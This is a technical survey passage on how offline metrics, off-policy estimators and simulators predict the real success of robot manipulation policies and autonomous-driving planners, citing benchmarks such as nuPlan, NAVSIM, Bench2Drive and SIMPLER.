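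### How actions respond to a changed instruction

Many newer policies receive a written instruction as well as camera images. A policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed if the scene shows which task the demonstrator would have done. Developers can quickly test for this by measuring action sensitivity, which is how much the policy's action changes when it receives the same recorded observation with a different instruction.

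Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, compared this measure with what policies did in rollouts. They trained policies on ten simulated manipulation tasks in sequence, using eight methods for retaining earlier skills. After the last task, they gave the policies instructions that the scene made impossible, such as a request involving an absent object. For an original instruction $l$ and a changed instruction $l'$, action divergence is

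$$\text{AD} = \frac{\big\| \mu(o, l) - \mu(o, l') \big\|}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's mean action and $d$ is the number of action dimensions. Each dimension runs from -1 to 1, so AD lies between 0 and 1.

Across combinations of method and task, action divergence had a rank correlation of +0.26 with original-goal persistence, the share of rollouts in which the policy still completes the old task after the instruction changes. This correlation should be strongly negative if larger changes in action mean that policies are following the new instruction. A related measure, the drop in the log-probability of the expert's action when the instruction changes, had a correlation of +0.21.

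The positive sign may come from differences in skill. DMPEL, which performed best on the original tasks, had the largest action divergence and still completed the original task in 50.8% of rollouts with impossible instructions. L2M succeeded about 5% of the time even with correct instructions, so it had little chance of completing the original task when given impossible ones. Comparing policies with similar success on the original instruction would give a fairer test.

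Raghavan and colleagues also recorded how often the arm started to act, meaning that it moved by more than 1 cm or changed its gripper position. This rate correlated at +0.80 with how often the policy completed any goal on a list of valid ones. Some correlation is inevitable, because an arm that doesn't move can't complete a goal. Starting to act also isn't evidence that a policy understood its instruction. The methods started to act in 83% to 92% of rollouts with impossible instructions, which had no correct goal and for which staying still would usually have been better.

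When instructions changed one part of the task and were compatible with the scene, DMPEL reached the new goal without also completing the old one in only 21.7% of rollouts. Success also fell for every method when the instruction was only paraphrased. Policies should be sensitive to changes in meaning but not in wording, so a single average over all altered instructions would be hard to interpret.

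Actions contain information about failure, but extracting it may require labelled rollouts. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the size of each action chunk and its disagreement with the previous one. Using the first quarter of each rollout, the network gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 70% to 83% of the time. They trained it on 50 rollouts with known outcomes per task, so a developer would have counted successes before using it.

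### Reweighting old runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from runs that other policies or people have already recorded, together with their outcomes. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce. If $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the $n$ recorded runs and $Y_i$ is the outcome of run $i$, then

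$$\hat S(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

Suppose an old policy passes the red ball on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. In 100 runs, it succeeds in 40 of 80 on the left and 18 of 20 on the right. A new policy goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, but otherwise behaves the same. We can estimate its success rate from the old runs by weighting each left-hand run by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each right-hand run by 0.8/0.2 = 4. This gives (40 × 0.25 + 18 × 4)/100 = 82%, compared with the old policy's 58%.

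The weights multiply across decisions, so the estimate becomes too noisy to use when there are many of them. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the new policy picks them 60% and 40% of the time. The weight then changes by a factor of 1.2 or 0.8 at each step, and the average squared weight after 300 steps is $1.04^{300}$, or about 129,000. At that point, it takes roughly 129,000 recorded runs to give as precise an estimate as one real rollout of the new policy.

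Robot policies usually differ by far more than that. A policy that always outputs one exact action will almost never match a recorded continuous action, so nearly all the weights are zero. Human demonstrations also don't include the action probabilities needed for the denominator of each weight. Researchers can train a model to estimate those probabilities, as *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) does, but this doesn't add runs in which the new policy's actions match the recorded ones.

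### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by learning a function $Q(o, a)$, the chance of success if the robot takes action $a$ now and then follows the new policy. It works as follows:

1. Label each recorded run with its outcome, $Y$.
2. At the last step of a run, train $Q$ to predict $Y$.
3. At every earlier step, find the action that the new policy would take at the next recorded observation, and train $Q(o_t, a_t)$ to predict the current estimate $Q(o_{t+1}, \pi(o_{t+1}))$.
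4. Repeat until the estimates settle, then average $Q$ over the recorded starting observations, using the new policy's first actions.

*On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) notes that this method beat other estimators in an earlier benchmark. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied it to camera-based manipulation in *RoboFQE*. On an SO-101, the kind of arm Cowling used, they combined 150 block-stacking demonstrations with 100 rollouts of a separate data-collection policy. They then estimated the success rates of three policies that had contributed none of the data.

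The true rates, from 100 rollouts per task, were 81.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$, 58.5% for SmolVLA and 33.0% for a behaviour cloning policy. The estimates had an average relative error of 7.5%, or about four percentage points for SmolVLA, and a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the true rates. This is promising, particularly because an automatic detector with only 83.3% accuracy labelled the outcomes. But the three policies' rates differed widely, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

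In simulation, Deng and colleagues estimated discounted return, which multiplies the value of success by 0.99 for each step a policy takes. The relative error was between 2.3% and 5.6% on four groups of tasks, but an accurate estimate of discounted return isn't the same as an accurate estimate of success rate. In the group with the longest tasks, a policy that succeeded 43% of the time had a return of only 0.029. The estimates still correlated with success at 0.89 to 0.96 across four checkpoints per group.

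In another simulated test, the policy had to complete five subtasks in a row. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its chance of completing the first at 95%, against a true 96%, but its chance of completing all five at 54%, against a true 76%. Deng and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the small number of recordings that begin a later subtask from the right situation.

### Separating fatal actions from harmless ones

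A developer who only wants to rank policies may not need an estimate of the success rate. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, treat evaluation as a classification problem. They call an action catastrophic if even the best possible policy could no longer succeed after it, and feasible otherwise. If $\varepsilon_c$ is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic mistake, and the world has no randomness of its own, then

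$$S(\pi) \;\ge\; 1 - T\varepsilon_c.$$

This resembles the earlier bound for pass-or-fail tasks, but it ignores harmless departures from the demonstrator's actions.

The difficulty is that a failed run doesn't show which action was fatal. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible, while an action in a failed run could be either. Irpan and colleagues therefore score a policy by how much higher its $Q$ values are on actions from successful runs than on all recorded actions:

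$$\text{SoftOPC}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(o,a) \mid \text{run succeeded}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(o,a)\big]$$

The score was tested on 15 models for grasping objects with real robots, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. It was computed from 4,000 recorded grasps, 40% of them successful, and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' success rates. An older measure, the sum of estimated advantages, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in simulation but only 0.50 on the real robots.

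The models in this study take whichever action has the highest $Q$ value, so their $Q$ functions determine their behaviour. An ordinary imitation-learned policy has no $Q$ function. A developer could fit one separately, but the score would then depend on how well that function describes the policy. The method also assumes that mistakes on recorded states reflect mistakes on the states the new policy would reach, which Irpan and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

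### Discounted liveness

Real rollouts have a time limit, and a robot that is still trying when time runs out gets the same label as one that has dropped the ball out of reach. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, try to tell these cases apart by estimating how far each state is from completion. In control theory, liveness concerns whether a system ever reaches a target set of states. Their value function follows the rule

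$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma \min\{\,l(s),\, V(s')\,\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $l(s)$ is -1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere. A state $k$ steps before success has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, the value is -0.81 ten steps before success and 0.27 a hundred steps before, and it approaches 1 if success never comes.

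Wang and colleagues first compute values for the states in successful runs. They then apply the rule to all the runs, using these values in place of $l(s)$. If a timed-out run passes through a state that resembles one a hundred steps before success, that state gets a value near 0.27 instead of 1, and the values of the states before it also improve.

The tests covered a vision-language-action model picking up a bowl in simulation, a diffusion policy on robomimic's nut task, and a person folding a cloth with a remotely controlled arm. Half the recorded runs for each task had timed out. The method was better than standard alternatives at detecting that success was within reach, and on the cloth task its score for this was more than twice the next best. It was slightly worse at detecting runs that would fail, because some states that lead to failure look like promising ones. The gains were smaller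 on the nut task, where the policy never recovered after dropping the nut.

None of these tests compares the success rates of different policies. The method also learns from labelled rollouts of the policy it evaluates, and those rollouts already provide a success rate. It seems more useful for finding when a run went wrong. If the success criterion includes a deadline, as Cowling's does, a time-out is a real failure and needs no correction.

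### What each method needs

| Method | Rollouts of the new policy | Recorded failures | Outcomes or reward | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State distance | yes | no | no | object positions or a good image encoding |
| Return under a learned reward | yes | no | inferred from demonstrations | one fixed reward for all policies |
| Action divergence | no | no | no | a changed instruction |
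| Importance sampling | no | yes | outcomes | action probabilities and similar policies |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | no | yes | outcomes | recordings of the situations the policy reaches |
| Off-policy classification | no | yes | outcomes | a $Q$ function for each policy |
| Discounted liveness | yes | yes | outcomes | recognisable similarities between runs |

Imitation-learning datasets often contain only successful demonstrations, which is a serious problem for value estimates. If every outcome is 1 and there is no discount, a $Q$ function that equals 1 everywhere satisfies every step of fitted Q-evaluation, so a policy that always fails could get an estimate of 100%. Off-policy classification compares the successful runs with all the runs, and in these datasets they are the same set, so every policy scores zero.

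A better algorithm can't solve this, because the recordings don't contain the information needed to estimate the value of an action that nobody took. Suppose there are two tables, one with a raised rim and one without, and the operator never nudges the ball towards the edge of either. The demonstrations on both tables then look the same apart from the rim, which plays no part in them. A new policy that nudges the ball towards the edge in 20% of its runs and otherwise always succeeds might succeed 100% of the time on the table with the rim and 80% on the other. No calculation from the demonstrated actions and outcomes can determine which figure applies. Successful demonstrations can still support a guarantee for a policy that almost never departs from them, as in the bounds on action error.

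Deng and colleagues supplemented their simulated demonstrations with 25 rollouts per task from partly trained policies. Cowling's 930 scored rollouts could be used the same way for the ball task, since they include hundreds of failures as well as successes. They would be most informative about new policies that make similar mistakes.

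## Trajectory error and closed-loop driving

Many driving policies output a path instead of a steering angle. Researchers call such a policy a planner. It predicts a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at fixed times over the next few seconds, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. The usual open-loop score for a planner is displacement error, the distance between the planned waypoints $\hat p_h$ and the positions $p_h$ that the human driver's car reached. Average displacement error (ADE) covers all $H$ waypoints, and final displacement error (FDE) covers only the last:

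$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\hat p_h - p_h\|, \qquad \text{FDE} = \|\hat p_H - p_H\|$$

Suppose a driver travels straight ahead at 10 metres per second for four seconds, with a waypoint every half second. Plan A safely follows the same lane at 9 metres per second, with an ADE of 2.25 m and an FDE of 4 m. Plan B matches the driver's speed but drifts steadily sideways, ending 1 m to the right, where it hits a cyclist. Its ADE is 0.56 m and its FDE is 1 m, so it scores four times better than Plan A on both metrics.

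A collision check on the recording would catch plan B. It places a box the size of the car at each planned waypoint and tests whether the box overlaps the recorded position of another road user. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

Closed-loop tests let the planner drive, usually in a simulator. One common benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is

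$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

where $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the penalty factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights therefore scores 49. Success is stricter. As *DriveDPO* (2025) defines it, the car must reach its destination within the time limit without any traffic violation.

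### Forty-five steering networks

Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues (2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts driving in CARLA. They trained 45 networks, varying depth, training loss, regularisation and the amount of data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours. They saved versions of each network during training and ran each version on 25 journeys in a town and weather it had not seen. The networks controlled only the steering. An expert program handled the throttle and brake, so the inertia problem, in which a stopped car never sets off again, could not arise.

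The table gives the strength of the Pearson correlation between each error and the success rate, ignoring the minus sign.

| Error measure | Validation images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong direction (left, straight or right) | front camera | 0.65 |
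| Relative error above a threshold | front camera | 0.64 |

The first remedy was to bring the validation data closer to the states that an imperfect policy reaches. One way was to include images from the side cameras, which pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, because these resemble the view from a car that has veered off course. Another was to disturb the expert's steering, which produces examples of recovery.

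The second remedy was to change the metric to a relative measure, the share of frames on which the steering error is at least a fixed fraction of the expert's steering angle. With a fraction of 10%, a one-degree error counts on a straight road but not in a 20-degree turn. Codevilla and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing one training setting at a time, in two towns. Selecting by the relative measure gave the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for squared error.

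Weighting errors by the car's speed, or accumulating them over several frames, did not help. An average can also hide a single critical error. Two of the networks had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed on every journey and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large, brief steering error in a turn.

These correlations exclude the half of the networks that scored worst on the offline metric. This narrows the range of policies, which tends to lower a correlation, and means different metrics may have been tested on different halves. The two metrics that looked promising also did less well when Aich and colleagues tested them on later models. Still, a correlation of 0.77 is about as high as one could hope for, because Codevilla and colleagues' own closed-loop measures correlated with each other at between 0.44 and 0.80.

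### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

For several years, researchers mostly compared planners by displacement error on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested what a planner needs to score well on this metric. They built a planner from a small network that received no camera images and no information about other road users. Its 21 input numbers covered the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

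The blind planner's average displacement error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a planner that uses cameras as well as the car's own motion, and 1.03 m for UniAD, another leading camera-based planner. With only past positions and headings as input, the blind planner's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m. The command revealed part of the trajectory the planner had to predict, because it depended on whether the human driver moved more than 2 m to one side over the next three seconds.

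The blind planner can't drive well, because its inputs, and therefore its plan, don't change when a child steps into the road. A policy can therefore have a low displacement error and still be certain to fail in some ordinary situations, which is clear even without a closed-loop test.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed past positions from the blind planner's inputs, because a human driver had produced them, and scored all the planners with the same code. The blind planner's trajectory error still averaged 0.35 m, against 0.37 m for VAD. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 m, better than UniAD (1.03 m) or VAD (1.25 m) when those planners received no information about the car's own motion. Straight driving made up 73.9% of the data.

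Li and colleagues also altered the inputs of the trained VAD planner. Replacing every camera image with a blank one ruined its detection of other objects but raised its displacement error only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 m. The planner had learned to rely mainly on the car's own motion, much as copycat policies rely on their previous actions.

The collision check did little to correct this. Zhai and colleagues' blind planner had a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The check was also too coarse for such comparisons. It divided the road into half-metre squares, and on that grid the human driver's path overlapped an obstacle in about 2% of samples, although the driver hit nothing.

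Li and colleagues therefore added a check for whether the planned path crosses the edge of the road. The blind planner crossed it in 2.9% of cases and UniAD in 1.6%, so UniAD, which uses cameras, did score better on this measure. But a planner can also score well by not moving. When VAD's speed input was set to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its rate of crossing the edge fell by half.

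Displacement error can rise when a planner learns useful information. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to also recognise the road layout, its displacement error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, but the planner crossed the edge of the road less often and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation data, so the improvement hardly affected the averages.

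The nuScenes results show that a planner can get a low displacement error by extrapolating the car's motion. They don't measure how well planners with low errors would drive, because none of these planners drove in a closed loop.

### The conflict on nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners. It uses nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, in which planners receive an exact map and the exact positions of other road users. nuPlan's open-loop score combines position and heading errors over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score rewards progress, safe distances, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, with heavy penalties for collisions or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

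| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, then learned | 84 | 92 |

IDM follows the centre of its lane and uses a formula more than twenty years old to keep a safe distance from the car in front. It had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every purely learned planner. The rank correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores is -0.77 over the first six rows, so a developer choosing by open-loop score would have picked one of the planners that drove worst.

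The last row helps explain the conflict. In nuPlan, the controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan before the planner makes a new one. PDM-Hybrid takes its first two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a learned network to adjust the waypoints after that. The adjustment doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

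Much of the open-loop score therefore measures how well a planner forecasts a part of the path that the car never follows. A planner can both forecast and drive well, as PDM-Hybrid does, and including it weakens the rank correlation to -0.36. Dauner and colleagues recommend limiting any such comparison to about two seconds.

Learned planners also have trouble using information about the car's own motion. Without the lane's centre line as input, adding two seconds of past motion to PDM-Open raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that motion information similarly lowered the closed-loop score of one planner trained by behaviour cloning from 61 to 55, though it barely changed another's. But it raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning in a closed loop from 79 to 90. The input itself is useful,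 but planners trained on recordings seem to learn to misuse it.

The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. The simulated traffic in these tests follows IDM, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) says may give IDM an unfair advantage as a planner. PDM-Closed chooses between candidate paths with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. A car that replays the human driver's recorded path scores only 80, below PDM-Closed, partly because the controller drifts from the path. The reversal therefore depends on one simulator's definition of good driving, but it doesn't depend on the simulated drivers, because IDM also beat the learned planners when the traffic replayed its recorded movements.

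### NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a general move from displacement error towards tests with some simulation. The benchmark introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024) is a compromise that uses real camera images without having to generate new ones.

1. The planner receives recorded sensor data and outputs a path for the next four seconds.
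2. A controller drives a simulated car along that path on a flat map. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the planner receives no further observations.
3. A set of rules scores the simulated drive.

The result is the PDM Score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road, so either failure makes the whole score 0. EP is the car's progress along the route relative to what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car is never too close to a collision at its current speed, and C is 1 if acceleration stays comfortable. The formula doesn't use the human driver's path, so plan A in the earlier example would lose only a little for slow progress, and plan B would score 0.

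The benchmark also leaves out scenes that a planner could solve by keeping a constant speed and direction, and scenes where even the human driver's path scored badly. Compared with the full recordings, this filtering lowered the constant-motion score from 79% to 22% and raised the human score from 91% to 95%.

*NAVSIM* reports that its PDM Score agrees better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than displacement-based scores do. Some of that agreement is expected because the PDM Score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop formula. A closed-loop benchmark with different rules would be a more demanding test.

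The original score still tests the planner only from positions that a human driver reached. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second stage, now part of NAVSIM's second version, to address this. Before any planner is tested, software generates synthetic camera views from positions near the recorded path. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes them as shifts and rotations of the car. The planner makes a new plan from each view. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, views closer to the end of the planner's first path count for more, and the weighted average multiplies the first-stage score:

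$$\text{score} = s_1 \times \sum_j w_j\, s_{2,j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Suppose a planner scores 0.9 from the recorded position. It then scores 0.8 from a nearby view with weight 0.7, but drives off the road and scores 0 from another with weight 0.3. The weighted average of the nearby scores is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.50. The first stage alone would not have shown that the planner can't recover from the second nearby position. The method applies the same remedy as the side cameras used in 2018, but it generates the extra views instead of recording them.

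### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, from May 2026, compares the original PDM Score with driving scores on Bench2Drive. It collects published results for 15 methods, eight of which have both scores.

| Planner | Collision score (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDM Score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
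| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The PDM Score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score and orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. The correlation is 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision score. The study reports a correlation of -0.36 between displacement error and driving scores across seven planners, though its own table gives -0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

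Choosing by PDM Score would have selected DriveSuprim, which succeeded on 60% of routes, over SparseDriveV2, which succeeded on 70%. The regret was 10 percentage points in success rate and 6 points in driving score. The same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, so noise could account for much of this gap.

Eight planners are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and the one for 0.45 from roughly -0.4 to 0.9. The apparent advantage of progress over collisions is therefore uncertain. It also depends heavily on SafeDrive, without which the collision correlation rises to 0.67. The collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

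The planners aren't a random sample either. They differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and their developers chose to report results on both benchmarks. General progress in the field raises both scores over time. Ranking the eight planners by when they first appeared gives a correlation of about 0.6 with the driving score. Among the five with the highest PDM Scores, which are the ones a developer would probably consider, the correlation between PDM Score and driving score falls to 0.60.

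The study attributes SafeDrive's poor result to excessive caution, which is plausible in general but fits the figures badly. SafeDrive does have the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance, and Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. But SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which overtook it on Bench2Drive. The driving scores in the table also come from a version of the benchmark that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 on this version and 65.9 on the one that deducts points. Records of SafeDrive's individual infractions would show whether caution was the cause.

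The study also proposes a simpler score, NC × DAC × EP, which matches the correlation of 0.90. Several other simple formulas do equally well on the same eight planners, so the data don't favour this one. The score also multiplies averages taken over the whole dataset, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reconstructing the PDM Score that way. If a planner makes full progress without a collision in one scene and crashes without making progress in another, its scene scores average 0.5, but multiplying its average collision score by its average progress gives 0.25.

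### Remaining reasons for disagreement

NAVSIM largely removes two reasons why displacement error misleads. It accepts safe paths that differ from the recorded one, and its choice of scenes makes extrapolation much less effective. Pseudo-simulation partly removes a third reason by testing the planner away from the recorded path. But the planner's own actions don't determine which views are generated, and a rollout can reach many positions that those views don't cover.

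Accumulated mistakes remain a problem because a Bench2Drive route requires many successive plans, while pseudo-simulation adds only one. If one planner has a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each four-second stretch and another has a 2% chance, their four-second scores would differ by only about a percentage point. Over a two-minute drive of 30 stretches, the first would avoid serious mistakes about 74% of the time and the second about 55%.

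Other drivers' reactions are also hard to include. If a car cuts into a gap, the driver behind may brake, but a replayed driver continues as recorded. The replay may show a collision that the other driver would have prevented, or make a manoeuvre look safe when it would have made someone swerve. Pseudo-simulation can't fully solve this because its follow-up scenes are generated before the planner makes its first plan, so the other cars' starting positions in those scenes can't depend on that plan.

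NAVSIM penalizes excessive caution less than Bench2Drive does. A planner that stands still for four seconds, comfortably and at a safe distance, can receive a PDM Score of 7/12, or 0.58, in NAVSIM. On Bench2Drive, a planner that never moves completes none of its route and scores 0. A planner that hesitates at every junction would lose a little in NAVSIM but might run out of time on a long Bench2Drive route. The May 2026 study recommends adding a penalty for slow driving to NAVSIM, which would reduce this difference.

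Finally, the two benchmarks use different images and controllers. NAVSIM uses real photographs and the same simple controller for every planner, while Bench2Drive uses computer-generated images and requires each method to convert its path into steering and throttle. A planner could therefore do worse on Bench2Drive because it handles computer-generated images badly, which would not be a reason to choose a different planner for real roads.

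### Scaling a single design

Comparing versions of one design avoids many of these differences between planners. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations of real driving. Displacement error on 1,300 held-out recordings fell by about 12% with each doubling of the data. The closed-loop results, from 100 scenes reconstructed in a simulator, were less regular. Navigation and efficiency scores kept rising, but safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first and then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly.

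Zheng and colleagues conclude that displacement error follows a power law in the amount of data but closed-loop performance does not. The two measures could still rank the models the same way. A score with a maximum must eventually level off, even if the failures that lower it keep falling at a constant rate. The two tests also used different scenes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the tests' settings were not fully aligned.

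A 2025 Waymo technical report by Baniodeh and colleagues measured closed-loop failures instead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* summarises the report as finding that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures both followed power laws as data and computing power grew within one family of models, but that the relationship did not hold across different designs. This makes open-loop loss more credible for deciding whether to enlarge a particular model, but doesn't show that it can distinguish between models of the same size. More data and computing power could lower both measures separately, as more demonstrations did on Cowling's arm. Testing this would require training several planners at each scale on the same data, with different random seeds or settings, and scoring them on both measures.

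## Success in simulators and learned world models

In a closed-loop simulator, a robot policy's actions determine the images it receives next. A simulated rollout can therefore include compounding errors, repeated actions and arms that never start moving, none of which appear in held-out demonstrations. Unlike off-policy value estimates, a physics simulator doesn't require recorded failures. It can also run a task to the end, while NAVSIM tests only one or two short plans.

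Simulated success is a proxy for real success. A simulated ball may slip or roll differently from a real one, and computer-generated images may differ from the camera images the policy trained on. The success check can also differ. A physics simulator tracks the ball's exact position, but a learned video model produces only images, so a person or a program has to judge success from them.

### Errors that preserve the ranking

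Suppose each real rollout has a simulated counterpart with the same starting conditions. Let $a$ be the probability that the simulated rollout succeeds when the real one does, and $b$ the probability that it succeeds when the real one fails. A policy with true success rate $S$ then has an expected simulated success rate of

$$q = aS + b(1 - S) = b + (a - b)S.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every policy and $a$ is larger than $b$, the simulator ranks the policies correctly even if its absolute success rates are wrong. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in reality scores 54% in the simulator, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 48%. A developer would choose the better policy but might wrongly reject it as too unreliable. Detecting the difference between the two policies also takes five to six times as many rollouts in the simulator, because the gap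 shrinks from 10 points to 6 and success rates near 50% are noisier.

The order changes when $a$ or $b$ differs enough between policies. If the better policy is unusually sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm, its $a$ might be only 0.5. It would then score 45% and fall behind the other policy.

### SIMPLER

In 2024, Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for policies trained on real data. They assessed it with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which they also proposed. The environments represent two common laboratory set-ups, one with a Google robot and one with a WidowX arm. Li and colleagues wanted a simulator just realistic enough to rank policies, so they concentrated on the controller and the images.

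To match the controller, they took action sequences recorded on the real robot and executed them in the simulator. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimised

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \|x_t - x'_t\| + \phi_t \big)$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the real and simulated gripper positions and $\phi_t$ measures the difference in orientation. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up with the same actions.

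They matched the simulated images to real ones by placing a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated robot and objects, projecting photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones, and adjusting the arm's colours. The Google robot's arm changes appearance as it moves, so they averaged the results over four versions of its colouring.

They compared six policy checkpoints on three Google robot tasks. When the simulated images were matched to real ones, simulated and real success had a Pearson correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056, averaged over the tasks. When simulated results were instead averaged over many randomly altered backgrounds, textures and lights, the correlation was 0.778 and the MMRV was 0.143. Action error on held-out demonstrations tracked real success much less closely, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

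The six checkpoints ranged from one at the start of training to fully trained policies, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A single correlation of 0.92 from six policies would also have a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.99. But the simulator did well on each of the three tasks, and on the WidowX set-up it ranked all the policies correctly on all but one task.

In another test, Li and colleagues evaluated three policies on opening and closing a drawer, matching different parts of the image to reality. The results show that absolute accuracy and ranking can change separately.

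| Parts matched | Gap between real and simulated success | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 points | 0.087 |
| Background | 20 points | 0.087 |
| Drawer and robot | 33 points | 0.087 |
| Background and drawer | 25 points | 0.142 |
| Background, drawer and robot | 14 points | 0.050 |

Adding only the background photograph made the success rates more accurate but did not improve the ranking. Matching the drawer as well made the ranking worse. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistent images, such as a realistic drawer beside an artificial-looking robot, harm some policies. Matching everything gave the best result on both measures.

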